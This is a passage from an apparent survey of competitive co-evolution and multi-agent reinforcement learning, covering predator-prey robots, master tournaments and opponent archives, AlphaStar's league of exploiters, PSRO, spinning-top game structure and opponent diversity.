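Game length also complicates the comparison. A trained attacker beat random defenders in 14 steps, which left little time for tactics. It used the tandem tactic 0.33 times per game, compared with 8 times when both sides learned. That is a 24-fold difference per game, but only about a fourfold difference per step. Correcting for game length widens the difference for the defenders, so their result is more robust. They survived for 216 steps against a random attacker and still hardly ever spread out.

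Even so, the researchers counted the defenders' tactics against different attackers in the two conditions. Defenders that know how to spread out may have no reason to do so against an attacker that wastes its energy. A fair comparison would test both groups of defenders against the same skilled attacker.

The tactics are also simpler than their names suggest. The paper counts a tandem attack whenever one unit enters a lane a step after another, whatever their strengths, although it describes the tactic as a sturdy unit shielding a dangerous one. The paper also describes a cycle in which flanking leads to spreading, spreading to tandem attacks, and tandem attacks to focusing. But by the end of training, the attacker used both of its tactics in more than nine games out of ten, which looks more like a growing repertoire than a cycle. The published curve of survival times can't settle the matter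 because it illustrates the general pattern and doesn't plot data from a single run. The study also didn't test its agents against opponents from other training runs, so the defenders may have become good at surviving in general or only at surviving the attacker they trained against.

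## Robots that evolve as predator and prey

OpenAI's researchers could see that their hide-and-seek agents kept changing strategy, but they could not tell from the score whether either team was improving in general. Researchers who evolve robots had run into this problem two decades earlier and had developed tests for such improvement. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano asked whether two populations of robots that evolve against each other really enter an arms race.

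A program tests a population of robot controllers, copies the most successful ones with random mutations, and repeats the process with the copies. The robots do not learn during their lives, but predators and prey still face opponents that change from one generation to the next.

### A chase in a white box

Nolfi and Floreano used small wheeled robots called Kheperas in a square arena 47 cm across with high white walls. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view, in which the prey appeared as a black spot. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast. Both had infrared sensors that detected objects within 3 to 4 cm, with blind spots at the rear left and rear right.

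A small neural network drove each robot's two wheels, and the robot's genome listed the strengths of the network's connections. Each generation had 100 predators and 100 prey, and each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 50 seconds. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0. The best 20 robots on each side had five offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this for 100 generations and repeated the whole experiment ten times. Their results come from a simulator, but physical robots performed about as well and evolved in a similar way. Real-world noise did eliminate some fragile strategies.

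This all-or-nothing score doesn't indicate how to hunt. Against an expert prey, nearly all random predators would score 0, leaving no better ones to select. Nolfi and Floreano call this the bootstrap problem. Co-evolution can avoid it because the first prey are as clumsy as the first predators.

The robots became competent, but they kept returning to the same few strategies. Predators either chased the prey or stayed in roughly one place and attacked when the prey came into a good position. Prey either kept still near a wall until a predator came close or drove quickly around the arena. Chasing works against prey that keep still, so the prey start driving, and the slower predators can no longer catch them. The predators then do better by waiting for prey to drive past. But a waiting predator is no threat to prey that keep still, so the prey stop driving, and chasing works again.

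In the best of the ten runs, the prey began driving fast in generation 21, stopped in generation 36 and rediscovered the strategy in generations 58 and 98. The predators began lying in wait in generation 10, stopped in generation 38 and returned to it in generation 57. The prey usually changed strategy first, and the predators followed.

Some prey combined their two strategies by circling slowly until they sensed a predator and then speeding away. In principle this works against both kinds of predator, but the prey sometimes noticed a predator too late when it approached from a blind spot. The cycle therefore depended partly on the robots' bodies, because prey with such poor senses could improve only so far before switching strategy became the better option.

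### Testing every generation against every other

Like the rewards in hide-and-seek, these scores can't show whether both sides are improving, because the predator's and the prey's scores in any contest add up to 1.

In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) distinguishes global progress from two narrower kinds. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, and historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.

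To look beyond local progress, Nolfi and Floreano saved the best predator and best prey of every generation and later had every saved predator face every saved prey. They call this a master tournament. The two tables below show invented results for four generations. In the first, the robot with the higher skill level wins. The predators' levels are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the prey's are 0, 2, 2 and 4.

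| Progress | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Total catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | **catch** | escape | escape | escape | 1 |
| Predator 2 | catch | **escape** | escape | escape | 1 |
| Predator 3 | catch | catch | **catch** | escape | 3 |
| Predator 4 | catch | catch | catch | **escape** | 3 |

In the second table, the robots go through the cycle that Nolfi and Floreano observed. The predators chase for two generations and then lie in wait for two. The prey keep still in the first generation, drive in the second and third, and keep still again in the fourth.

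| Cycling | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Total catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | **catch** | escape | escape | catch | 2 |
| Predator 2 | catch | **escape** | escape | catch | 2 |
| Predator 3 | escape | catch | **catch** | escape | 2 |
| Predator 4 | escape | catch | catch | **escape** | 2 |

Contests between robots of the same generation, in bold, have the same results in both tables, but contests between distant generations differ. With progress, the last predator still catches the first prey, and the first predator can't catch the last prey. With cycling, both results are reversed. The totals rise in the first table and stay at two in the second.

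The results from the real robots looked more like the second table. Averaged over the ten runs, tournament scores did not rise. In the best run they rose for a while and then dropped suddenly, and later robots sometimes lost to much earlier ones.

A master tournament of 500 generations requires 250,000 contests. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures, made of blocks, that fought over a cube. They tested only about every tenth generation, which cut the number of contests to 2,500 and still showed the long-term trends. If a champion loses to an opponent that its ancestors could beat, for example, its lineage has lost an ability. Champions with nearly identical results against all opponents are probably variants of one type.

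Miconi and Channon also warn that even a perfect grid covers only the opponents from a single run. A population of robots might improve steadily against those opponents and still lose to a population from another run, so they recommend testing robots against opponents from independent runs.

### Archives of past opponents

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed keeping old champions in a "hall of fame" so that later generations could not afford to forget how to beat them. It works like this for predators, and in the same way for prey:

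1. After each generation, the program saves a copy of the best prey.
2. It tests each new predator against a sample of these saved prey from throughout the run.
3. It ranks the predators by their average results and breeds from the best.
4. It adds the next generation's best prey to the archive and repeats the process.

The saved robots never breed again and serve only as test opponents. Suppose the archive holds one prey that keeps still and one that drives. A predator that only chases or only lies in wait catches one of the two, so it gains nothing by switching to the other strategy. A predator that can do both catches both prey, so selection now favours it.

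*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes two companion methods from Rosin and Belew's work. In fitness sharing, the robots that beat a given opponent split one point. If ten predators catch the same prey, each gets 0.1, but a predator that catches a prey no other predator can catch gets the full point, which helps rare skills survive. Shared sampling reduces the number of contests by choosing a small set of test opponents with different strengths.

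When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents from all previous generations instead of the last ten, tournament scores rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before but refined them instead of abandoning them. The best robots from these runs tended to beat the best from the ordinary runs, though by less than expected from their tournament scores.

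Once the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view, both populations made sustained progress even without an archive, presumably because the prey could see well enough to keep refining one strategy. Adding an archive raised the tournament scores further. Yet in direct contests, robots trained without an archive tended to beat those trained with one, although results varied a lot between runs.

One reason may be that the archive trains robots on the same kind of opponents that the tournament later uses to test them. Another, which Nolfi and Floreano suggest, is that current opponents matter less as the archive grows. By generation 100, a robot that meets ten random past champions will on average meet only one from the last ten generations. The rest no longer adapt, so they create no new challenges.

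In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) use a different kind of memory, a single reference opponent that they keep for a long time and replace only under strict conditions. They score each individual against both this opponent and the current population. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, their method came close to equilibrium, while the same evolutionary method without the reference opponent drifted away from it. In a version with 1,000 strategies, their method reduced the distance from equilibrium by only about 4 per cent. They did not test the method on pursuit.

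### Does the opponent have to keep evolving?

The previous section's experiments with attackers and defenders on a grid did not settle whether an agent needs an opponent that keeps adapting or just a skilled one. Nolfi and Floreano tested this by taking the best prey from each co-evolutionary run, stopping it from evolving, and trying to evolve new predators against it from scratch. They did the same with the roles reversed, trying to evolve new prey against the best predators.

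In most of their set-ups, the new robots soon beat the old champion, even when the champion came from a run with clear progress. Each champion apparently had a simple weakness that an opponent could find if the champion never changed. A robot that beats many earlier opponents can therefore still lose to a specialist.

They found an exception in a larger arena with 13 obstacles, where the robots carried lamps and located each other with light sensors. Most of the evolved prey waited until a predator was about 10 cm away and then fled, so the predator had to follow a faster robot. In eight of ten attempts, the new predators never caught this prey more than 15 per cent of the time. The predators that had evolved alongside such prey caught the best of them at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten runs.

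The new predators failed because of the bootstrap problem, which the others had avoided by starting with easier prey. This is some of the most direct evidence that the order of challenges matters as well as the final opponent's skill. But it applies only to predators, because new prey always learned to escape even the best predators.

Nolfi and Floreano conclude that cycling is not a failure if no single strategy works against everything the other side can do, because the best a population can then do is switch strategies to suit its current opponent. Robots that could switch within their own lifetimes would then have a large advantage. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and none of the robots in these experiments could switch in this way.

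### Filtering out the specialists

Twenty-one years later, Simione and Nolfi (2019) reported in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* what they believe is the first long-term global progress in such robots. They blame cycling on "opportunistic" mutations, which improve a robot's results against its current opponents but worsen them against others. To counter this, they hold some opponents back during training and test the robots against them.

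Their method keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. When it is the predators' turn to evolve, it works as follows:

1. The program sorts the prey into ten groups of eight, so that the prey in each group are vulnerable to similar predators, and picks the best prey from each group.
2. For each of these ten prey, it picks the predator that does best against it.
3. For 100 generations, each chosen predator produces one mutated copy per generation. The copy replaces its parent if it does at least as well against the ten prey.
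4. The program tests the ten evolved predators and the 80 original ones against all 80 prey and keeps the best 80 predators. Results against strong prey count for more.
5. It repeats these steps with new selections. After 500 generations the two sides swap roles, and the prey evolve.

Step 4 removes the opportunists. Suppose a predator's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 against the ten training prey but falls from 0.5 to 0.4 against the other 70. Ignoring the extra weight for strong prey, its overall average drops from 0.5 to about 0.44, so it ranks below the predator it came from.

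Simione and Nolfi tested the method on simulated robots in a 3-metre arena. The prey could drive slightly faster, and both kinds of robot slowed down as they tired. Each trial lasted up to 100 seconds, and the score depended on how long the prey survived. If the predator caught its prey after 40 seconds, the predator scored 0.6 and the prey 0.4. Evolution ran for 150,000 generations, 1,500 times as many as in 1998, and the researchers repeated each condition five times.

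By the end of the run, predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The last prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. To look for global progress, Simione and Nolfi also matched robots from throughout the run against opponents from the final generation, which the earlier robots had never met. By this measure, predators kept improving until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000.

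A simpler version of the method, which kept the filter but chose opponents less carefully, gave similar figures of 90,000 and 110,000, though its robots did worse against those from the full method. A version without the filter produced no sustained progress of either kind, even though its robots trained against all 80 current opponents instead of ten. Facing more opponents was therefore not enough to stop the cycling. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the filter caused the progress.

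The paper's claim of global progress over more than 100,000 generations fits the prey better than the predators, and it gives little information about how fast that progress was. Predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the test could easily have missed a small improvement, so the predators' progress may have slowed without stopping.

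The robots' movements also became more complex, which the researchers measured by how much speed and turning changed from moment to moment. Across generations, complexity rose and correlated with performance at 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. But two quantities that both increase over time will correlate even if neither causes the other, and some individual improvements made the behaviour simpler.

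The 1998 study suggested that a richer environment might delay cycling, because skills such as avoiding obstacles stay useful whatever the opponent does. When Nolfi and Floreano used five different arenas, some runs showed clear progress, but the average rose only slightly and only for the first 20 generations. Simione and Nolfi added a pillar to their arena and found no effect on progress, though one pillar is probably too small an addition to settle the question.

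### Four methods compared

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared the filter with three kinds of archive. They ran each method ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run. This total included the filter's extra tests, so the filter had no advantage in computing time. At the end, the best predator from each of the 40 runs faced the best prey from every run.

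| Method | How it works | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Keeps the best robot of every generation | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Limits the archive to 25,000 robots and discards weak ones | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Ten populations share one archive | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Uses the filter and no archive | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made progress overall, but only the Generalist's robots improved consistently throughout the run, while the others' performance sometimes fell. According to the paper's abstract, only the Generalist is capable of global progress. This overstates the result, because in the paper's own results the archives also led to global progress in the long term.

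The filter may not explain all of the Generalist's advantage either. On each side, the Generalist evolves a population of 80 parents, while Archive and Maxsolve* each start from a single parent and Archive* from ten. The scores broadly rise with the number of parents, so some of the advantage may come from having more varied robots. The comparison did not include a version of the Generalist without its filter, which would have helped to separate the two effects, as it did in 2019.

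Even the best method produced robots with odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator did well against most prey, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth. On average, these robots beat more kinds of opponent, including ones from separate runs, but a robot that does well on average can still lose to a simple tactic.

### New behaviour that is no more complex

Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, looked for arms races in Avida, a virtual world inhabited by small computer programs that reproduce and mutate. The experimenters do not score these programs. To reproduce, prey must find enough food, and predators must find and kill several prey. The researchers ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 prey generations.

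They measured the complexity of behaviour by how often an organism's actions used information from its sensors. Prey that evolved with predators used sensor information in 9.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that evolved alone. Adding walls to the world had no detectable effect. So predators drove an escalation in complexity, as the arms-race idea predicts.

But the prey also switched between equally complex strategies, a process Wagner and colleagues call a strategy chase. In their example, a grey moth is probably safer if it prefers to rest on grey trees rather than black ones, but neither preference is more complex. Similarly, prey in the experiment changed how often they moved and turned. In 27 of the 30 populations with predators, they settled into a pattern of frequent movement that prey without predators never adopted.

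To test whether these changes helped, the researchers placed prey from different times in each run with predators from the midpoint of the same run. The predators succeeded less often in attacking prey from later in the run. Overall, attack rates on the evolving prey fell by about a third. They kept falling during a long period when the prey's use of sensor information barely changed, so the prey were improving without becoming more complex.

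The Avida prey improved in the sense that they did better against the same predators. The amount of new behaviour would not have been enough to show this. Wagner and colleagues added up how far each population's rates of moving and turning shifted over time, and the total was about 75 per cent higher for prey that lived with predators. But a population that kept switching between two strategies, as the Khepera robots might have done, would also build up a large total. Neither the novelty nor the complexity of a strategy shows whether it is an advance.

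Evolving with predators also gave the prey an advantage when no predators were present. When the researchers put prey that had evolved with predators and prey that had evolved without them together in a new world without predators, a typical population from the first group won 23.5 of its 30 contests, while a typical population from the second won 7. Making the prey unable to see food reduced the first group's reproductive success by about 10 per cent and barely affected the second's. Wagner and colleagues think that the first group had reused their skill at sensing and avoiding predators to sense and approach food. By contrast, the hide-and-seek agents' experience of building forts gave them no head start when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder.

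The experiment does not show that the predators had to keep evolving to produce any of these results. The comparison populations had no predators, and the researchers did not test skilled predators that never changed. They acknowledge that they did not examine how far each side's changes drove the other's.

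## A league of opponents in StarCraft

Even a champion among Nolfi and Floreano's robots could lose to a newcomer that had evolved specifically to beat it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained against opponents of this kind. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a "league" in which some agents learned to play the game well, others learned only to beat them, and frozen copies of past players remained available as opponents. Both sides in StarCraft have the same goal, unlike predators and prey, but they also risk cycling through the same strategies.

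### Starting from human games

Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and loses once all its buildings are destroyed. Players see only what their own units can see. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and an agent chooses from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. There are three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings.

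Trial and error alone is a poor way to find new strategies in StarCraft. An agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. The resulting agent already ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

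Every agent in the league started as a copy of this imitator. It then received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with a penalty if its choices differed too much from the imitator's. Some agents also received extra reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game, which kept a range of human strategies in use.

### Three kinds of agent

Twelve agents learned at the same time, and the program regularly added frozen copies of them to the league. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players.

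| Agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and frozen players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents only | Each time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All frozen players | With a 25 per cent chance each time it adds a copy |

A main exploiter needs only one strategy that the current main agents can't counter, and doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or reaches its time limit, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitator so that it can find a different weakness. The main agents then have to learn to beat the copy. An exploiter that wins fewer than 20 per cent of its games can practise against older main agents first, which avoids the bootstrap problem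 that some of the newly evolved robots couldn't overcome.

League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies can be fragile, because the main exploiters don't target league exploiters.

### Choosing the next opponent

Main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents, as in ordinary self-play, and 50 per cent against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15 per cent were against past main agents they could no longer beat and old main exploiters.

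The program estimated the agent's chance x of beating each frozen player and chose that player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Choosing all frozen players with equal probability would have wasted many games on opponents that the agent already beat every time. For struggling agents, the program used x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength. The table shows both rules for three frozen players, with p = 2.

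| Agent's chance of winning | Share of games under (1 − x)² | Share of games under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

If the agent only tried to raise its average result against 900 players, it could ignore one exploiter that always beat it, and its average would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. Under the first rule, that exploiter becomes one of the agent's most frequent opponents.

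### What the league added

To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss agents only. They first left out the exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. The rating in the next table is a version of Elo. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
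|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the mixture, which means the mixture would win about 52 per cent of games between them. But the self-play agent typically lost more often than not to at least one of its earlier versions, a sign of forgetting. Agents that met only past versions forgot much less but were far weaker after the same amount of training.

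Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An agent rated 1,824 should beat one trained with the mixture alone in about 76 per cent of games. This is good evidence that exploiters help, though the comparison somewhat favours agents trained with them. The test opponents included 40 players from a full league, 20 of them exploiters, so these agents had practised against similar opponents. Each exploiter also uses computing power that might otherwise have gone into longer self-play.

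Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without it had a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which had discovered forts and ramps from scratch, the StarCraft agents didn't learn to play the game through competition alone at this scale. League training refined and combined strategies that people had already found.

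In the full league, the main agents appeared to keep improving rather than cycle through strategies, as recent ones consistently beat older ones. Early players had little weight in the Nash equilibrium mixture of all players. One player created on day 20 entered the mixture immediately but had dropped out by day 25, because newer players dominated it. The main agents also improved against a separate set of agents that followed particular human strategies, so they weren't only learning to beat the league.

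The exploiters, meanwhile, did form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. About three million of these sets included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The league had more exploiters than main agents, which explains part of this 15,000-fold difference but probably not all of it.

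### Matches against people

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. It had some advantages: it didn't have to move a camera around the map, it faced looser limits on its speed, and Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype that did use a camera later lost to Komincz.

The 2019 version used an in-game camera and could perform at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the game's public server. In its 30 final games as each race, it won 25 as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. These results placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and made it the first program to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league, without simplified rules.

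The opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the matches therefore don't measure how easily someone could exploit the agent through repeated play.

DeepMind had run that kind of test a year earlier, with agents that played Capture the Flag in the first-person game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how 30 agents trained together in teams of two, mostly with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Altered copies of stronger agents periodically replaced weaker ones. Each agent also had its own internal reward for events such as picking up a flag, and these rewards evolved along with the population.

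Pairs of these agents captured an average of 16 more flags per five-minute game than pairs of experienced human players. The researchers then gave two professional games testers unlimited attempts against one pair. When every game used a new map, the testers won 25 per cent of games after twelve hours of practice. On a single fixed map, they learned to win consistently within six hours by mapping the routes the agents usually took and avoiding those routes when carrying the flag. Training in a population of 30 had produced agents that could deal with unfamiliar maps and teammates, but they still had habits that an observant opponent could exploit.

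It is hard to tell how much the population contributed to the agents' skill, because the agents trained through self-play instead also had a simpler memory and no evolving rewards. Those rewarded only for wins and losses learned nothing, and those that received the game's normal points stopped improving below the level of strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation, which is unsurprising because copies of strong agents repeatedly replace weak ones.

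### Policy Space Response Oracles

Both projects train each agent against a changing mixture of opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a general algorithm of this kind, Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any method that finds a good response to given opponents. The algorithm works as follows:

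1. Give each player one policy, such as acting at random.
2. Let every combination of policies play many games, and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to assign each policy a probability. These probabilities form the player's meta-strategy.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies to the population, fill in the missing results and return to step 3.

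The opponents don't learn during step 4, which removes the moving-target problem within each round, while the changing mixture supplies new challenges between rounds.

The probabilities in step 3 determine the training method. If the newest policy gets all the probability, the learner responds only to its latest opponent, like the one that went from rock to paper to scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and probabilities from a Nash equilibrium give the double oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that an equilibrium can assign some policies zero probability, which leaves the learner unprepared for them, so they gave every policy a minimum probability.

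They tested a faster, approximate version in laser tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam. Two agents that had learned together, each treating the other as part of the environment, scored a combined 30.4 points per game on a small map. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the combined score fell by 34 per cent, to 20.0. On the largest of three maps, it fell by 72 per cent. With the new method, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. Agents that practise against a mixture are evidently much less specialised to their training partner.

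Results in a small version of poker were more mixed. PSRO initially approached an equilibrium faster than a form of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up harder to exploit. PSRO did better against weak fixed opponents. A mixture of opponents that helps an agent learn to exploit mistakes is not necessarily the best one for making the agent hard to exploit.

PSRO also requires a lot of computation. With 100 policies per player, a two-player game has 10,000 pairings to evaluate, and a three-player game has a million combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the game simulations, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write the policies as programs.

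### Levels that contain cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* works out how many opponents a learner needs to avoid cycling through strategies without improving. It does this for a simplified game in which strategies fall into distinct skill levels. Every strategy beats all those on lower levels, and cycles occur only within a level.

Suppose a game has several levels, each with its own rock, paper and scissors. Rock 2, for example, beats everything on level 1 but loses to Paper 2. One learner has to beat only its latest opponent. Another keeps three opponents, has to beat them all, and then replaces the oldest with its new strategy. Both learners always choose the weakest strategy that meets their requirement.

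| Step | Beats only the latest opponent | Beats all three kept opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock 1 | Rock 1, Paper 1, Scissors 1 |
| 1 | Paper 1 | Rock 2 |
| 2 | Scissors 1 | Paper 2 |
| 3 | Rock 1 | Rock 3 |
| 4 | Paper 1 | Paper 3 |

The first learner can stay on level 1 forever, but the second has to leave it immediately because nothing on level 1 beats all three of Rock 1, Paper 1 and Scissors 1. Paper 2 is enough at step 2, but nothing on level 2 beats both Rock 2 and Paper 2, so the second learner has to move up again at step 3.

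The paper generalises this argument, assuming that the levels form a spinning top. A population that starts below the widest level will reach the top if it has at least as many members as that level has strategies. If it has already passed the widest level, it needs only as many members as there are strategies in the highest level it has reached. A new strategy that beats every member can't come from a lower level, or from a level that the population already contains in full.

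The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The game must be a symmetric two-player zero-sum game with cleanly separated levels, and training must always find a strategy that beats every member of the population if one exists. The formal statement does not specify which member the new strategy replaces, but this matters because a learner that always discarded its newest member could still cycle. It might keep two level 1 strategies forever while its third member changed from Rock 2 to Paper 2 to Scissors 2 and back.

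Smaller populations don't necessarily cycle, because the size given above is sufficient but may not be necessary. Two opponents would have been enough in the example above, but they aren't always. For example, a level could have seven strategies, numbered 0 to 6 in a circle, where each beats the ones one, two and four places ahead. For any two of these strategies, a third on the same level beats both, so a learner with two opponents may never have to move up.

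In real games, the widest level could be enormous. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In this construction, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and then one loses on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play like this, but no population could cover all the strategies in such a cycle.

The paper suggests that good starting points, such as imitation of people, place the learner high on the spinning top, where the levels are narrower. This could explain how a league of only 900 players can work. It fits AlphaStar's dependence on human data, but that dependence doesn't prove the explanation. The data may have helped mainly because the agents didn't have to discover how to use each kind of unit.

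The researchers also tested the effect of population size in several small games, including Connect Four and 3-by-3 Go, using about 1,000 computer players for each game. Their learner started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, larger ones got further before cycling, and above a certain size almost all reached the strongest strategies. However, the learner picked its strategies from a ready-made list, whereas a real agent has to discover them. No population size helped in an artificial game that was entirely cyclic.

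AlphaStar's league also had the spinning-top shape, but this is weaker evidence about StarCraft than it seems. The league's early players look as if they were trying to lose, partly because all the later players had trained to beat them. The paper acknowledges that the shape therefore describes the league and not necessarily the game.

### When are opponents diverse?

Adding members to a population helps only if their strategies differ meaningfully from those already in it. A learner facing a league of 50 agents that all play rock in slightly different ways still learns only to play paper. In *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue that multi-agent learning guarantees different opponents but not diverse ones, and that merely different opponents can leave an agent cycling through strategies without improving.

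They note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of diversity. One approach they consider promising uses the determinant, which measures the area or volume that a set of vectors spans. For example, each vector could list an opponent's results against the same two test strategies. If one opponent scores (1, 0) and another scores (0, 1), the determinant is 1. If the second scores (0.9, 0.1) instead, the determinant falls to 0.1, and if both score (1, 0), it is zero. Two opponents that move very differently can therefore add almost nothing to this measure if their results are similar.

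A high diversity score doesn't make an opponent useful, because a player that loses in an unusual way may increase the determinant without pushing other players to improve. Yang and colleagues therefore treat encouraging behaviour that is both diverse and effective as an open problem. AlphaStar's exploiters are a practical answer because they have to win, which requires a weakness in the main agent but no general definition of diversity.

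### Choosing the opponent and the world together

A league changes the opponents but usually not the environment. MAESTRO, which Samvelyan (2024) presents in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, chooses both. It looks for combinations in which the learner's regret is high, meaning that the learner scores much less than it could have.

A training method has to choose the opponent and the environment as a pair. Suppose a racing agent has two rivals, one cautious and one aggressive. On a gentle track, its regret is 0.6 against either rival. On a winding track, its regret is 0.1 against the cautious rival and 0.9 against the aggressive one. A method that chose the track separately would pick the gentle one, because its average regret is higher (0.6 compared with 0.5). Yet the agent has most to learn from racing the aggressive rival on the winding track. MAESTRO therefore keeps a separate list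 of high-regret environments for each opponent in its population and trains the learner on the most promising pairs.

Samvelyan tested this in laser tag and car racing. As training went on, the laser tag arenas gained more walls and the tracks more sharp bends. Harder tasks alone would not show that the agents had improved, so Samvelyan evaluated them on human-designed arenas and Formula 1 circuits that had not appeared in training. The agents also competed against specialists trained on those tracks and arenas. According to the thesis, the method made agents progressively more robust and general. Because a program selects the environments, the method is partly automatic curriculum design and not purely an autocurriculum.

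The thesis also searches for high-regret situations to examine an agent after training, in this case TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football. A program varied the positions of the players and the ball, compared TiZero with other policies in each situation, and kept the worst cases it found for each of 160 areas of the pitch. The search revealed a range of weaknesses, including some that involved the offside rule.

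## One to three hunters learning to chase, cooperate and hold back

AlphaStar's league had almost 900 players, too many for anyone to follow individually. With one to three predators, researchers can trace which chased, which waited and how each responded to the others. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the predators' speed or how they share a catch.

### Two walkers on a line

The smallest possible case has one predator and one prey on a row of cells. *Smart walkers in discrete space* (Peri, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a row of 11 cells, with the predator starting on the left and the prey on the right. Each turn, both move one cell or stay, and they cannot pass each other. The game ends when they land on the same cell, which gives the predator +1 and the prey −1.

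Both learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. A situation here is a pair of positions, so each table has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 entries. After each move, the program updates the entry for the chosen action:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (r + γ × best value in the next situation)

Here r is the reward and α sets how strongly new experience overrides old. The discount factor γ is 0.8, so a catch five turns away counts for about 0.33 points and a catch ten turns away for only 0.11. The predator therefore does better by catching the prey sooner, while the prey benefits from delaying the catch. On a closed line, the prey cannot escape a predator that keeps chasing it. Without the discount, it would lose one point whenever it was caught, so it would gain nothing by running. After training, the prey retreats to the far right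 and the predator follows.

Peri and colleagues track learning through policy entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. They scale it so that a random walker scores 1 and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation scores 0. An agent that chooses its three moves with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent scores about 0.36. Policy entropy fell for both predator and prey during training. "Configuration entropy", which measures how widely the pair spreads over all possible positions, also fell. An observer can estimate it without seeing either policy, and the researchers suggest it could be used to gauge how much intelligent behaviour a pair has acquired.

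Low entropy shows only that behaviour is not random. A prey that always ran towards the predator would also score 0. In the paper's main experiments, where only one walker learns, the walker that earned the most reward had the highest entropy, because its task required little more than walking at random.

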